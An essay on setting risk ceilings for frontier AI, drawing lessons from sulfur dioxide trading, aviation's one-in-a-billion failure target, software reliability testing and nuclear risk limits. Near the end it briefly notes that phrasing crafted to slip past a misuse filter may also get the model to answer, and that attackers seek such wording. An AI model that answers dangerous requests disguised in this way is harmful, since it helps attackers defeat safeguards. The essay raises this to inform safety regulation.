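The government issues a fixed number of allowances each year, each permitting one ton of sulfur dioxide emissions. It gave most of them to existing plants for free, and plants can sell spare allowances or save them for later. Monitors inside the smokestacks measure emissions continuously. If a monitor breaks, the plant must fill the gap with increasingly high estimates, so it gains nothing by leaving the monitor broken. After each year ends, every plant must hand over one allowance for each ton it emitted.

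A plant without enough allowances to cover its emissions pays an automatic penalty, which PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) puts at about $5,053 per excess ton for 2025. Under the federal rules, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2025), the owner must also offset the excess tons and can still face further fines.

Between 1990 and 2004, coal plants increased their electricity output by about 25 percent, while the power industry's sulfur dioxide emissions fell by about 36 percent. Emissions per unit of electricity must have fallen by nearly half. A rate standard, which limits emissions per unit of electricity, would have cut total emissions by only 20 percent with that growth if it had been set to cut them by 36 percent at constant output.

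Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, judge that the program performed well, but they attribute much of its low cost to the government's earlier deregulation of the railroads, which happened to make western coal cheaper to ship. The cap let plants switch to that coal, whereas a rule requiring scrubbers would have made them install the equipment anyway.

The market later collapsed, which Schmalensee and Stavins blame on court decisions and the new rules that followed. Part of the problem was that a ton of sulfur dioxide released upwind of a city does more harm than a ton released over the ocean, so later rules restricted trading between states.

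The original cap still exists but no longer restricts anyone. Other pollution rules and cheap natural gas pushed emissions far below it, and Congress never lowered it to match. EPA's 2025 auction brought in one cent per allowance and $2,500 in total (EPA, 2025). Sulfur dioxide emissions from coal plants rose more than 18 percent that year, from about 597,000 to 705,000 tons, according to *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026). The cap did not prevent this increase because it would have allowed more than twelve times the 2025 total.

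### The waterbed effect

When a cap does restrict emissions, a cut by one polluter lets others emit more. Since 2005 the European Union has capped carbon dioxide from power plants and heavy industry, and companies trade allowances as in the American program. Suppose Germany closes a coal plant that emitted 10 million tons a year. The plant no longer needs its 10 million allowances, so their price falls and a Polish power company or a Spanish cement maker buys them. The EU's total emissions stay the same even though Germany's have fallen. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one side of a waterbed makes the other side rise.

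A government can prevent it by cancelling the allowances that its policy frees, which lowers the cap. The EU partly automated this step with its market stability reserve, which began operating in 2019. When companies hold a surplus of more than 833 million unused allowances, the reserve withholds some of the allowances due for auction. For a large surplus, the amount withheld was set at 24 percent of the surplus per year. In 2023 the EU also began cancelling allowances in the reserve above a certain level, starting with about 2.5 billion.

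If Germany's closure adds 10 million allowances to a large surplus, the reserve withholds 2.4 million of them in the first year, 1.8 million in the second and 1.4 million in the third, or about 5.6 million in total. If the EU cancels those, more than half of the original emissions cut becomes permanent. This works only while the surplus stays large. It can also backfire if a government announces a closure many years ahead. Companies then expect allowances to become cheap, so they save fewer and emit more now. The surplus shrinks, and the EU cancels fewer.

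A ceiling on AI risk would have the same side effect. Suppose a developer is at its ceiling and wants to expand. If it invents a better misuse filter, its estimated risk falls, and it can release the model more widely until it reaches the ceiling again. The wider release offsets the entire safety gain, so the public is no safer than before the invention. If the ceiling is well above the developer's current risk, total risk can even rise. A fixed ceiling therefore limits how much developers can offset safety gains by expanding, but it does not preserve those gains for the public unless someone lowers it as safeguards improve.

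### When does a limit beat a price?

A regulator could also charge for each ton of pollution and let firms decide how much to emit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared such a charge with a limit on emissions. The two could achieve the same result if the regulator knew exactly what it cost firms to cut pollution, so Weitzman asked which does better when the regulator is unsure of that cost.

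If the regulator underestimates the cost, a limit forces firms to make cuts that are too expensive, while a charge lets them pollute too much. Which mistake is worse depends on two slopes. Let b be how quickly the harm from one more ton increases as emissions rise, and let c be how quickly the cost of cutting one more ton increases as cuts get deeper. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, the expected advantage of a charge over a limit is

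σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

A limit works better than a charge when the harm from each extra ton of pollution rises faster than the cost of cutting each extra ton. For example, if a lake can absorb 100 tons of a chemical but its fish die at 110, a charge set slightly too low could let companies release enough to kill them, so a limit is safer. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, builds up over many decades. One year's emissions change the total only slightly, so each ton does about as much harm as the next. Many economists favor a carbon tax partly for this reason.

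For AI, the answer depends on what the regulator limits. If it limits the yearly chance of a given catastrophe, each extra 1 in 10,000 adds the same number of expected deaths, so b is close to zero and, under the formula, a charge on risk is better. If it limits capability, and danger rises sharply once models can design a pathogen, b may be very large, which would make a limit better.

There are two other reasons to favor limits over charges. First, Weitzman assumes in his formula that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about harm, but a sudden advance in AI could make a model both more profitable and more dangerous. A fixed charge would then let developers expand just when they should hold back. Second, a charge on risk requires an estimate of the risk, just as a ceiling does. The regulator can't avoid making that estimate by waiting for a disaster and billing the company,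 because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

### Does AI risk behave like sulfur dioxide?

The sulfur program depended on a monitor in each smokestack, but an AI regulator would have to limit an estimate of risk that the developer may have helped to produce. If the true risk is ten times the estimate, a company can comply while creating ten times the intended risk. The program's rule for broken monitors could still work for AI. If a regulator assumed the worst wherever evidence was missing, developers would have a reason to gather it.

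Tons of sulfur dioxide can simply be added together, but AI risks add up only roughly. If two models can explain the same step in making a pathogen, the second adds little to what an attacker can already do. But if one model is good at biology and the other at planning laboratory work, together they may be more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks.

Emissions trading is even harder to apply to AI. Sulfur dioxide from different places was only partly interchangeable, and a chance of a power cut is far less interchangeable with an equal chance of a pandemic. But a ceiling doesn't require trading. The fixed number of allowances limited total sulfur emissions, and trading made that limit cheaper to meet.

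AI misuse also involves adversaries, who look for the weakest protection. Suppose a company has ten equally capable models. Nine block 99 percent of dangerous requests and one blocks 50 percent. The average is about 94 percent, but attackers who can choose will use the model that blocks only 50 percent. For the same reason, a careful company's filters may send attackers to a competitor. Misuse would then shift between companies, much as emissions shift in the waterbed effect, even without a cap.

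Finally, sulfur dioxide does its harm gradually. A plant that exceeds its allowances by 1,000 tons does a little extra damage and can make up for it the next year. Regulators can monitor the damage to lakes and adjust the cap. An AI catastrophe may happen all at once and be impossible to reverse, so a regulator would have to enforce a ceiling before release and leave a margin for error. The regulator would also learn little from several years without a disaster. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 100 per year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one.

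The basic arithmetic of rates and totals still applies despite these differences. A regulator that wanted to cap a measurable total might choose the computing power used to train AI models, since units of computing power are countable, additive and largely interchangeable. In Helfand's ranking, this is a limit on the polluting input, which restricts output more than a cap on emissions does because cleaning up emissions doesn't help a firm meet the limit. Total risk could still rise under the cap as algorithms improve.

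## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion target come from, and what does it limit?

Aviation regulators face a problem closer to AI's than pollution regulators do, because they limit the chance of disasters that should almost never happen, rather than something they can measure. Their best-known figure is one in a billion per flight hour, which Koessler and colleagues give as an example of a risk threshold. The figure applies to a single type of system failure. An aircraft's systems can fail in many ways, so the figure is not the chance that an airliner will crash.

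### What the rule requires

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of airliner in the United States. Manufacturers must identify the aircraft's "failure conditions", which are dangerous or inconvenient states caused by failures or errors, such as the loss of all flight controls. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure.

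The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a non-binding guide for manufacturers. The guide interprets the regulation's phrase "extremely improbable" as an average probability "on the order of" one in a billion per flight hour or less, and allows that three in a billion may be close enough. The regulation contains no number for the phrase. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that last revised these requirements, defines it as not expected to happen during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type.

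The guide pairs each level of severity with an allowed probability:

| Severity | Typical effects | Allowed frequency in words | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable: may happen to every airplane of the type | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote: may happen several times across a number of airplanes | About 1 in 100,000 |
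| Hazardous | Crew can't be relied on to cope, or a few people are badly hurt or killed | Extremely remote: may happen a few times across all airplanes of the type | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected on any airplane of the type | About 1 in a billion |

The allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 with each step in severity above minor. The scale ends at "multiple deaths", meaning two or more, so a failure that kills two people faces the same limit as one that kills 400. That may be acceptable for aircraft, which carry a limited number of people, but an AI catastrophe has no comparable maximum death toll.

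Aviation combines its risk ceiling with a required safeguard that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if that failure is very unlikely. If a valve fails only once in a trillion hours, the manufacturer still can't let the aircraft's survival depend on that valve alone. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier version of the guide, told manufacturers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however reliable it was. The 2024 version keeps this principle, with narrow exceptions for failures that any experienced engineer would rule out.

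### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

The number goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. The FAA describes how Britain's Civil Aviation Authority reasoned:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 percent of them resulted from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, which is one per 10 million hours.
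3. On Concorde, the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions should therefore be no more than 1 in 10 million per hour.
4. An aircraft has at most 100 such conditions, so each may use one-hundredth of that total.

In figures, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The British authority at first set only the limit in the third step, which covered all the aircraft's systems together. During Concorde's certification it found that adding up every hazard was too laborious, so it added the fourth step, which let engineers check each condition separately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same reason in its guidance accompanying *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and admits that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, and the probabilities have not changed since Concorde.

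Accounts differ on how often aircraft systems caused accidents before the target was set. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they had been causing about four accidents per 10 million hours, and the target of less than one was meant as an improvement. In EASA's account, they had been causing about one, and the aim was only that new designs should do no worse.

The assumption of 100 catastrophic failure conditions matters more today. If a complex modern aircraft had 300 and each exactly met the one-in-a-billion limit, their combined probability would be 3 in 10 million per hour, three times what the British authority originally allowed. The total could be much lower, since many conditions may be far less likely than the limit. But a manufacturer can meet the limit for every condition without calculating the total.

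### What the number leaves out

The FAA warns that its probabilities are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. The British estimate was that about nine in ten severe accidents had causes other than the design of aircraft systems, and the second step of the derivation excluded those accidents.

Pilot error is the largest omission. EASA reports that crew performance and error are significant factors in a majority of airliner accidents, yet both agencies consider it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews or maintenance workers. Manufacturers must still consider such mistakes and design against them. But the analysis may assume that crews respond correctly to a warning if they would recognize it and could respond without too much work. If a failure happens once in 10 million hours and crews mishandle it one time in 50, the result is two crashes per billion hours, but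 an analysis that assumes a correct response would count none.

The FAA also excludes sabotage and similar deliberate acts from the external events that manufacturers must consider. With AI, much of the concern is that people will deliberately misuse a model. A ceiling on the risk of AI-assisted terrorism would therefore require an estimate of how likely deliberate attacks are, which aviation's ceiling does not require.

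The FAA also treats design and software errors separately from parts that wear out. A worn part may fail at a rate that engineers can measure, but a programming error is present in every copy of the software from the start. For complex systems, where nobody can test every possible state, the FAA has manufacturers follow a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors, which is stricter where an error could do more harm. This process does not produce a probability of failure. AI models are more like these complex systems than like parts that wear out.

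The limit also doesn't apply to certain physical failures, including jammed flight controls, bursting engine rotors and broken propellers, which other rules cover. The FAA exempted jams because it considered it impractical to assign them numerical probabilities. It also exempted emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment, because too many factors affect how an evacuation unfolds. For this equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests. So even in aviation, which has decades of data, the regulator relies on required safeguards where it can't estimate the risk.

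Finally, the limit applies only to failure conditions that someone has identified. Engineers look for them by examining each function of the aircraft and asking what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. If they miss one, nobody calculates its probability, and the aircraft can pass every calculation despite the flaw. The FAA therefore treats the number as only part of the evidence. It will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

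### What happens when traffic doubles?

Because the target is a rate ceiling for each failure condition, the number of accidents it permits also depends on how many conditions there are and how much people fly:

expected accidents = failure conditions × probability per hour × hours flown

Suppose the world's airliners fly 100 million hours a year, a round figure for illustration, and every aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions exactly at the limit. The expected number of accidents from these failures is 100 × 10⁻⁹ × 100 million, or 10 a year. If traffic doubles to 200 million hours, the expected number rises to 20, even though every aircraft still complies.

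The verbal definition of "extremely improbable" comes closer to a total ceiling, because it covers the whole life of every airplane of a type. If a type has 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, a given catastrophic failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would be expected 0.06 times in those 60 million hours. It is reasonable to say that nobody expects it to happen. If the manufacturer sells 10,000 airplanes instead, the expected number is 0.6, and the chance of at least one such accident is about 45 percent. The design still meets the numerical limit, but it hardly fits the verbal definition.

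Even the verbal definition covers only one aircraft type at a time. The FAA says it wanted such a failure never to be expected on any airliner the standard covers. But it certifies types one by one, so each manufacturer has to make the case only for its own. If 20 types each had a 5 percent chance of a particular failure during their time in service, the chance of it happening to at least one of them would be 64 percent.

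### How flying became safer anyway

Airlines fly far more than they did in the 1960s, yet fatal accidents have become much rarer per flight. Much of the improvement came from investigating accidents and then changing designs, training and procedures. The one-in-a-billion target has stayed the same, so a stricter target can't be the reason.

The FAA wrote its 2024 rule on aircraft systems partly in response to accidents and to four recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US crashes. One called for reliable backup in the rudder controls of future airliners, and another for closer attention to parts that wear out. The rule also covers hidden failures, such as a backup system that breaks without anyone noticing, which may leave the aircraft one further failure away from a crash. Earlier rules allowed the FAA to certify designs with this weakness. Manufacturers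 must now eliminate hidden failures of this kind where practical, and otherwise limit how long they last.

Regulators have also worked on causes of accidents that the target doesn't cover, such as crew error. In 2007 EASA issued cockpit design guidance based on the assumption that even well-trained crews will make mistakes. Manufacturers must give crews clear information and, where practicable, equipment that helps them manage their errors.

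As with emissions, such changes reduce the total only if the rate falls faster than traffic grows, and the one-in-a-billion limit does not guarantee that. The aviation industry has also learned from crashes that each killed hundreds of people at most, but the first AI catastrophe could be far larger.

### A ceiling per query or per model

A ceiling on the risk of each AI query would have the same weakness as a ceiling per flight hour, and the number of queries can grow much faster than airline fleets. Aviation has a partial answer to dilution, the other weakness of limits on a rate. Suppose a failure can happen only during landing and has a probability of 5 in a billion per flight. Averaging that over a ten-hour flight would give 0.5 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit. The FAA doesn't allow this averaging. It has manufacturers divide the risk per flight by one hour, however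 long the flight is, so the failure counts as 5 in a billion per hour and exceeds the limit.

An AI regulator could similarly have developers calculate the risk of biological attack per biology query, leaving out the millions of requests to sort insurance claims. Those requests would then no longer dilute the calculated risk, but the total permitted risk would still grow with the number of biology queries.

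A ceiling on each model's yearly risk would cover all the queries to that model, but every new model would bring a new allowance, just as every new type of aircraft does. To keep total risk steady, a regulator would have to tighten a per-query ceiling as use grew, and a per-model ceiling as developers released more models.

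## How is an aircraft shown to meet one in a billion?

A manufacturer has to show that a new airliner meets the one-in-a-billion limit before it carries any passengers. Nobody can run the equipment for long enough to show this by counting failures.

### Why testing falls short

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a test so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would pass only 5 percent of the time:

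e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3 and T ≈ 3/λ

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

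Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies this kind of arithmetic to flight software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If ten copies were tested at once, the average wait for a single failure would be about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it would still be 114 years.

Programmers usually improve software by testing it until it fails, fixing the bug and testing again, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether they could predict a program's reliability from the trend across these fixes. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take over 300,000 years.

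Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In tests of one military-style command system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

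They also asked how much confidence a test without failures should give an observer. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, they would first need to see it run for a billion hours without failing. Any greater confidence has to come from evidence other than the test.

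### Multiplying small probabilities

For hardware, much of that evidence comes from analyzing the aircraft part by part. Engineers first identify the failure conditions and rate their severity, a step called hazard assessment. They can then draw a fault tree for each serious condition, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works down to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of rare failures when any one of them would be enough, and multiply the probabilities when several failures must happen together.

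Suppose an aircraft loses control only if both of its flight computers fail in the same hour, and each computer fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is ten times better than the limit. Engineers can check the figure for a single computer by running 100 of them for about four months without a failure. Testing the pair directly would take 30 billion hours.

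This calculation assumes that the two computers fail independently. Suppose instead that 1 percent of computer failures have a cause that disables both, such as an overheated equipment bay or a maintenance mistake repeated on each. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in 10 million per hour, 100 times the limit. Adding a third computer would make separate failures of all three extremely unlikely, but it would not help if the shared cause disabled the third one too. To meet the limit, the manufacturer would have to ensure that fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures had a shared cause.

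Engineers therefore search for common causes and remove them by giving each computer its own power supply, wiring and location. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, so the ban on catastrophic single failures applies to them too.

Some common causes come from outside the aircraft. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over Indonesia, and the crew glided for several minutes before restarting enough of them to land. Multiplying the four engines' small failure rates would have made losing all of them seem practically impossible. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that such ambiguities make redundancy calculations an imperfect guide to how backups perform in practice.

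Hidden failures also raise the risk. If the second computer fails silently and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5 percent of the time. The chance that the first computer fails while the second is broken is then 5 in 100 million per hour, 50 times the limit, even though both computers are as reliable as before. The manufacturer can fix this with more frequent checks or a warning light.

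The FAA's guide also lists protections that work whether or not the estimated probability of failure is correct. They include warnings, physical separation, limits on the damage a failure can do, and margins for unforeseen conditions.

### Why software gets a level and not a number

Installing a second copy of a program gives no protection against its bugs. Manufacturers can instead have separate teams write different versions and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each run once a second and fail once per million runs. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once per 100 million hours. If they don't, the chance of failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1 percent.

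Experiments suggest that the versions do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. An input that one team's program gets wrong is probably a hard one, so the next team's program is more likely to get it wrong too.

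For software, aviation regulators require a development process instead of a failure probability, and that process generally follows an industry standard called DO-178C. Each program gets a level based on the harm it could cause. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives for developing and checking the software. Level D, for software whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26, and Level E, for software that can't affect safety, has none.

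The objectives include written requirements, code that reviewers can trace to those requirements, and thorough testing. For Level A, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the brakes only when the wheels are down and the aircraft is on the ground, they must show that changing either condition alone changes whether the brakes deploy. This testing is expensive, and researchers have found it hard to show how much it improves reliability.

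A Level A program therefore has no proven failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In the terms of Rule A and Rule B, the manufacturer meets a risk ceiling for the hardware and a safeguard requirement for the software, then treats the two together as satisfying the ceiling.

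Littlewood and Strigini object that if a risk analysis of the whole aircraft calls for one in a billion, the figure has to cover design errors as well as worn parts, and following good practice does not establish it. A development method's good track record doesn't help much either. If all ten systems built with the method have succeeded, an observer with no earlier opinion of it should still expect a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will fall short.

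They suggest designing systems that don't need such extreme reliability from software. Under draft British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it had to act. Engineers can test a claim of one failure in 10,000, since about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support it with 95 percent confidence. A separate protection that works differently then has to provide the rest of the required safety.

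Some engineers object to leaving software reliability unquantified. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk that measurement would have revealed. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, which rules out using tests to demonstrate extreme reliability but not to measure more modest levels.

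### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX passed through this process, and two of the aircraft then crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, so a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. This classification allowed the failure to happen about once per 100,000 flight hours and exempted it from the rule against single failures, which applies only to catastrophic ones. The aircraft had two of the relevant sensors, but MCAS acted on a reading from just one.

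The classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the unwanted movement within seconds, counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, switch off the motor. If false activations had occurred at the permitted rate and one crew in ten had failed to cope, there would have been one crash per million flight hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

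Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests did not reproduce the faulty sensor reading. On the real flights, the faulty reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once. The board concluded that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. Indonesian investigators listed those assumptions and the reliance on a single sensor among the factors that contributed to the first crash.

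A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that, years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. The committee had also published an analysis from shortly after the first crash, in which the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA had issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

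The errors came before anyone multiplied probabilities. A fault tree with correct arithmetic can still be useless if someone has put the failure in the wrong severity class or assumed that the crew will save the aircraft. Congress passed a law in 2020 to reform certification, which called for manufacturers to document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements that requirement.

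### Did calculation make airliners safe?

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, thinks the calculations deserve little of the credit. His *Rational Accidents* argues that near-perfect reliability ought to be impossible, because even the most rigorous tests and models can contain undetectable errors. His *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains the difficulty as a "march of nines". Engineers who want a system to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours have to anticipate what can go wrong in that time. Each further factor of ten adds rarer coincidences, and by a billion hours these include many that nobody would think to test.

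Even a simple test involves debatable choices. The FAA checks that engines can survive bird strikes by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon, and experts still argue about which species to use, how many, and how fast. A small mismatch between the test and real bird strikes hardly matters if an engine only has to survive most of them, but it can invalidate a claim that the chance of failure is one in a billion.

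Yet airliners perform about as well as the calculations predict. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, attributes this to three habits that support one another:

- Airlines fly many nearly identical aircraft for many hours, so rare problems eventually appear.
- Investigators find out why aircraft fail, and manufacturers correct the cause. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 after cracks formed at the corners of their square windows, which pressure tests had not revealed, and airliners have had rounded windows since.
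- Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so old lessons still apply. They adopted computerized flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use, although both promised large savings in fuel.

On this account, a regulator assessing a new airliner is mostly judging whether it is similar enough to earlier ones for their safety record to apply to it. Downer's test case is Concorde, the aircraft for which regulators first devised the one-in-a-billion target. Concorde had the calculations, but its design departed from earlier ones, and it crashed once in about 50,000 flights. He considers that rate at least ten times worse than that of ordinary airliners.

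Concorde fits Downer's theory, but one crash is weak evidence. It is statistically compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. The accident also began when a strip of metal on the runway burst a tire, so it was not purely a failure of the aircraft's own systems.

Downer cites two defenses of engineering, the first from Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, who held that engineers seek what is useful more than what is true, so philosophical doubts about tests rarely stop them. The second is from the historian Edward Constant, who observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for bridges and computers but not for claims of one in a billion, which leave almost no room for a mistaken assumption.

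Engineers could add that they never relied on calculation alone, since the FAA also insists on judgment and backups. They could also dispute how stable the designs have been. Downer acknowledges research by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers consider the move to composites a radical innovation. Fault trees also show engineers which parts need backups and which backups share a weakness, so the calculations can improve a design even when the final figure is unreliable. Since successful airliners have had both the analysis and the long experience, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But the zero-failure arithmetic supports Downer's point that no test can confirm the calculated figure before an aircraft enters service.

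### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

Frontier AI at least matches aviation in volume of use. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so queries to all copies can be counted together, and a popular model may receive a billion a day. In three days, a developer could collect the 3 billion failure-free queries needed to support a failure rate of one in a billion. But at that rate, the model would still fail about once a day. To support a rate of one in a trillion, it would have to run for about eight years at the same volume without a failure.

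No frontier model stays in use that long. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in about five months, and each new version weakens the case for relying on the record of the last. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so they can't say how much an old program's record should count toward a new one. The problem is harder for AI because developers release new models largely to do things the old ones could not. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of vetted users first, which resembles aviation's use of military experience but lasted months instead of decades.

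AI developers have some advantages over the aviation industry in investigating and fixing failures. They can keep records of conversations, rerun the request that caused a problem and update every copy of a model they host in a day, whereas crash investigators may spend years searching the ocean floor. However, a fix can introduce new faults, and a developer may never learn that an answer helped someone build a weapon, because the harm happens elsewhere and much later.

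Independence is also hard to establish. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and the model behind it answers 1 in 1,000 of those it receives. If the two fail independently, 1 in a million dangerous requests succeeds. But if the wording that gets past the filter also gets the model to answer, as many as 1 in 1,000 could succeed. Attackers deliberately search for such wording, whereas a hazard to aircraft such as volcanic ash is not deliberate.

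Finally, engineers can't yet divide a model's weights into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide an aircraft into parts such as pumps and computers. They can draw fault trees for the safeguards around the model, such as access controls, filters and shutdown systems, and test each safeguard to a modest standard. For a filter, 30,000 trials without a miss would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but only against attacks like those in the trials.

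## How much AI risk would be too much, and who decides?

A regulator who wants a ceiling on AI risk has to choose a number. The one-in-a-billion figure is little help, because Britain's aviation authority calculated it from past accidents, and AI has no record of catastrophes. Regulators in other fields have set their limits in several ways, and those limits can differ by a factor of 100,000.

### How other fields chose their limits

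Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators set risk limits: looking at the risks people already accept, copying a limit from another industry or country, and weighing harms against benefits.

Britain's upper limit for nuclear plants, a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for a member of the public, fits the first method. British officials studied everyday risks such as driving, and the limit is close to the average risk of dying on Britain's roads in the 1980s. But a reactor's neighbors, unlike drivers, may not have chosen their risk. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those they don't.

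In Britain, an operator whose risk falls between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding protections until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. A plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 might have to install a cheap backup pump but not rebuild its containment dome. The principle gives firms a reason to keep improving after they have met the upper limit, though critics call it vague.

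The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from everyday risks. In 1986 it set goals that a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to either its neighbors' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer. Americans' ordinary risks were about 1 in 2,000 per year for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer, so the goals allow an added annual risk of about 1 in 2 million for accidents and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

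These risks are hard to calculate for a given plant, because they depend on the wind, the evacuation and where people live. The commission therefore uses a stand-in goal that severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. That meets the cancer goal if core damage would give a typical neighbor less than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer, since 1/10,000 × 1/50 = 1/500,000. The capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues favor for AI would similarly stand in for risks that are hard to calculate. The commission uses its goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new rules, not to pass or fail a single plant.

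Most regulators seem to have copied their limits. Many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year. Shipping regulators are among the few to have compared harms and benefits systematically. They calculated how much revenue airlines earned for each death and applied the same ratio to ships. As an invented example, if airlines earned $1 billion per death, a shipping business that earned $10 billion a year could cause ten deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

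The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues mildly supported basing AI risk limits on expert opinion, other industries' limits or cost-benefit analysis. Each option averaged about 0.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts were neutral about basing them on the risks people accept in daily life.

### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Regulators who permit lower frequencies for larger death tolls often draw the limit as a downward-sloping line on a graph called an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the deaths rise tenfold, the limit allows a large accident to contribute as many expected deaths as a small one. A steeper line sets a stricter limit on large accidents.

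Limits on how often an accident may kill 1,000 people can differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Under a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations, 1 in a billion is unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion is acceptable. Scope may explain part of the gap, if one limit covers many shipments and the other a single site.

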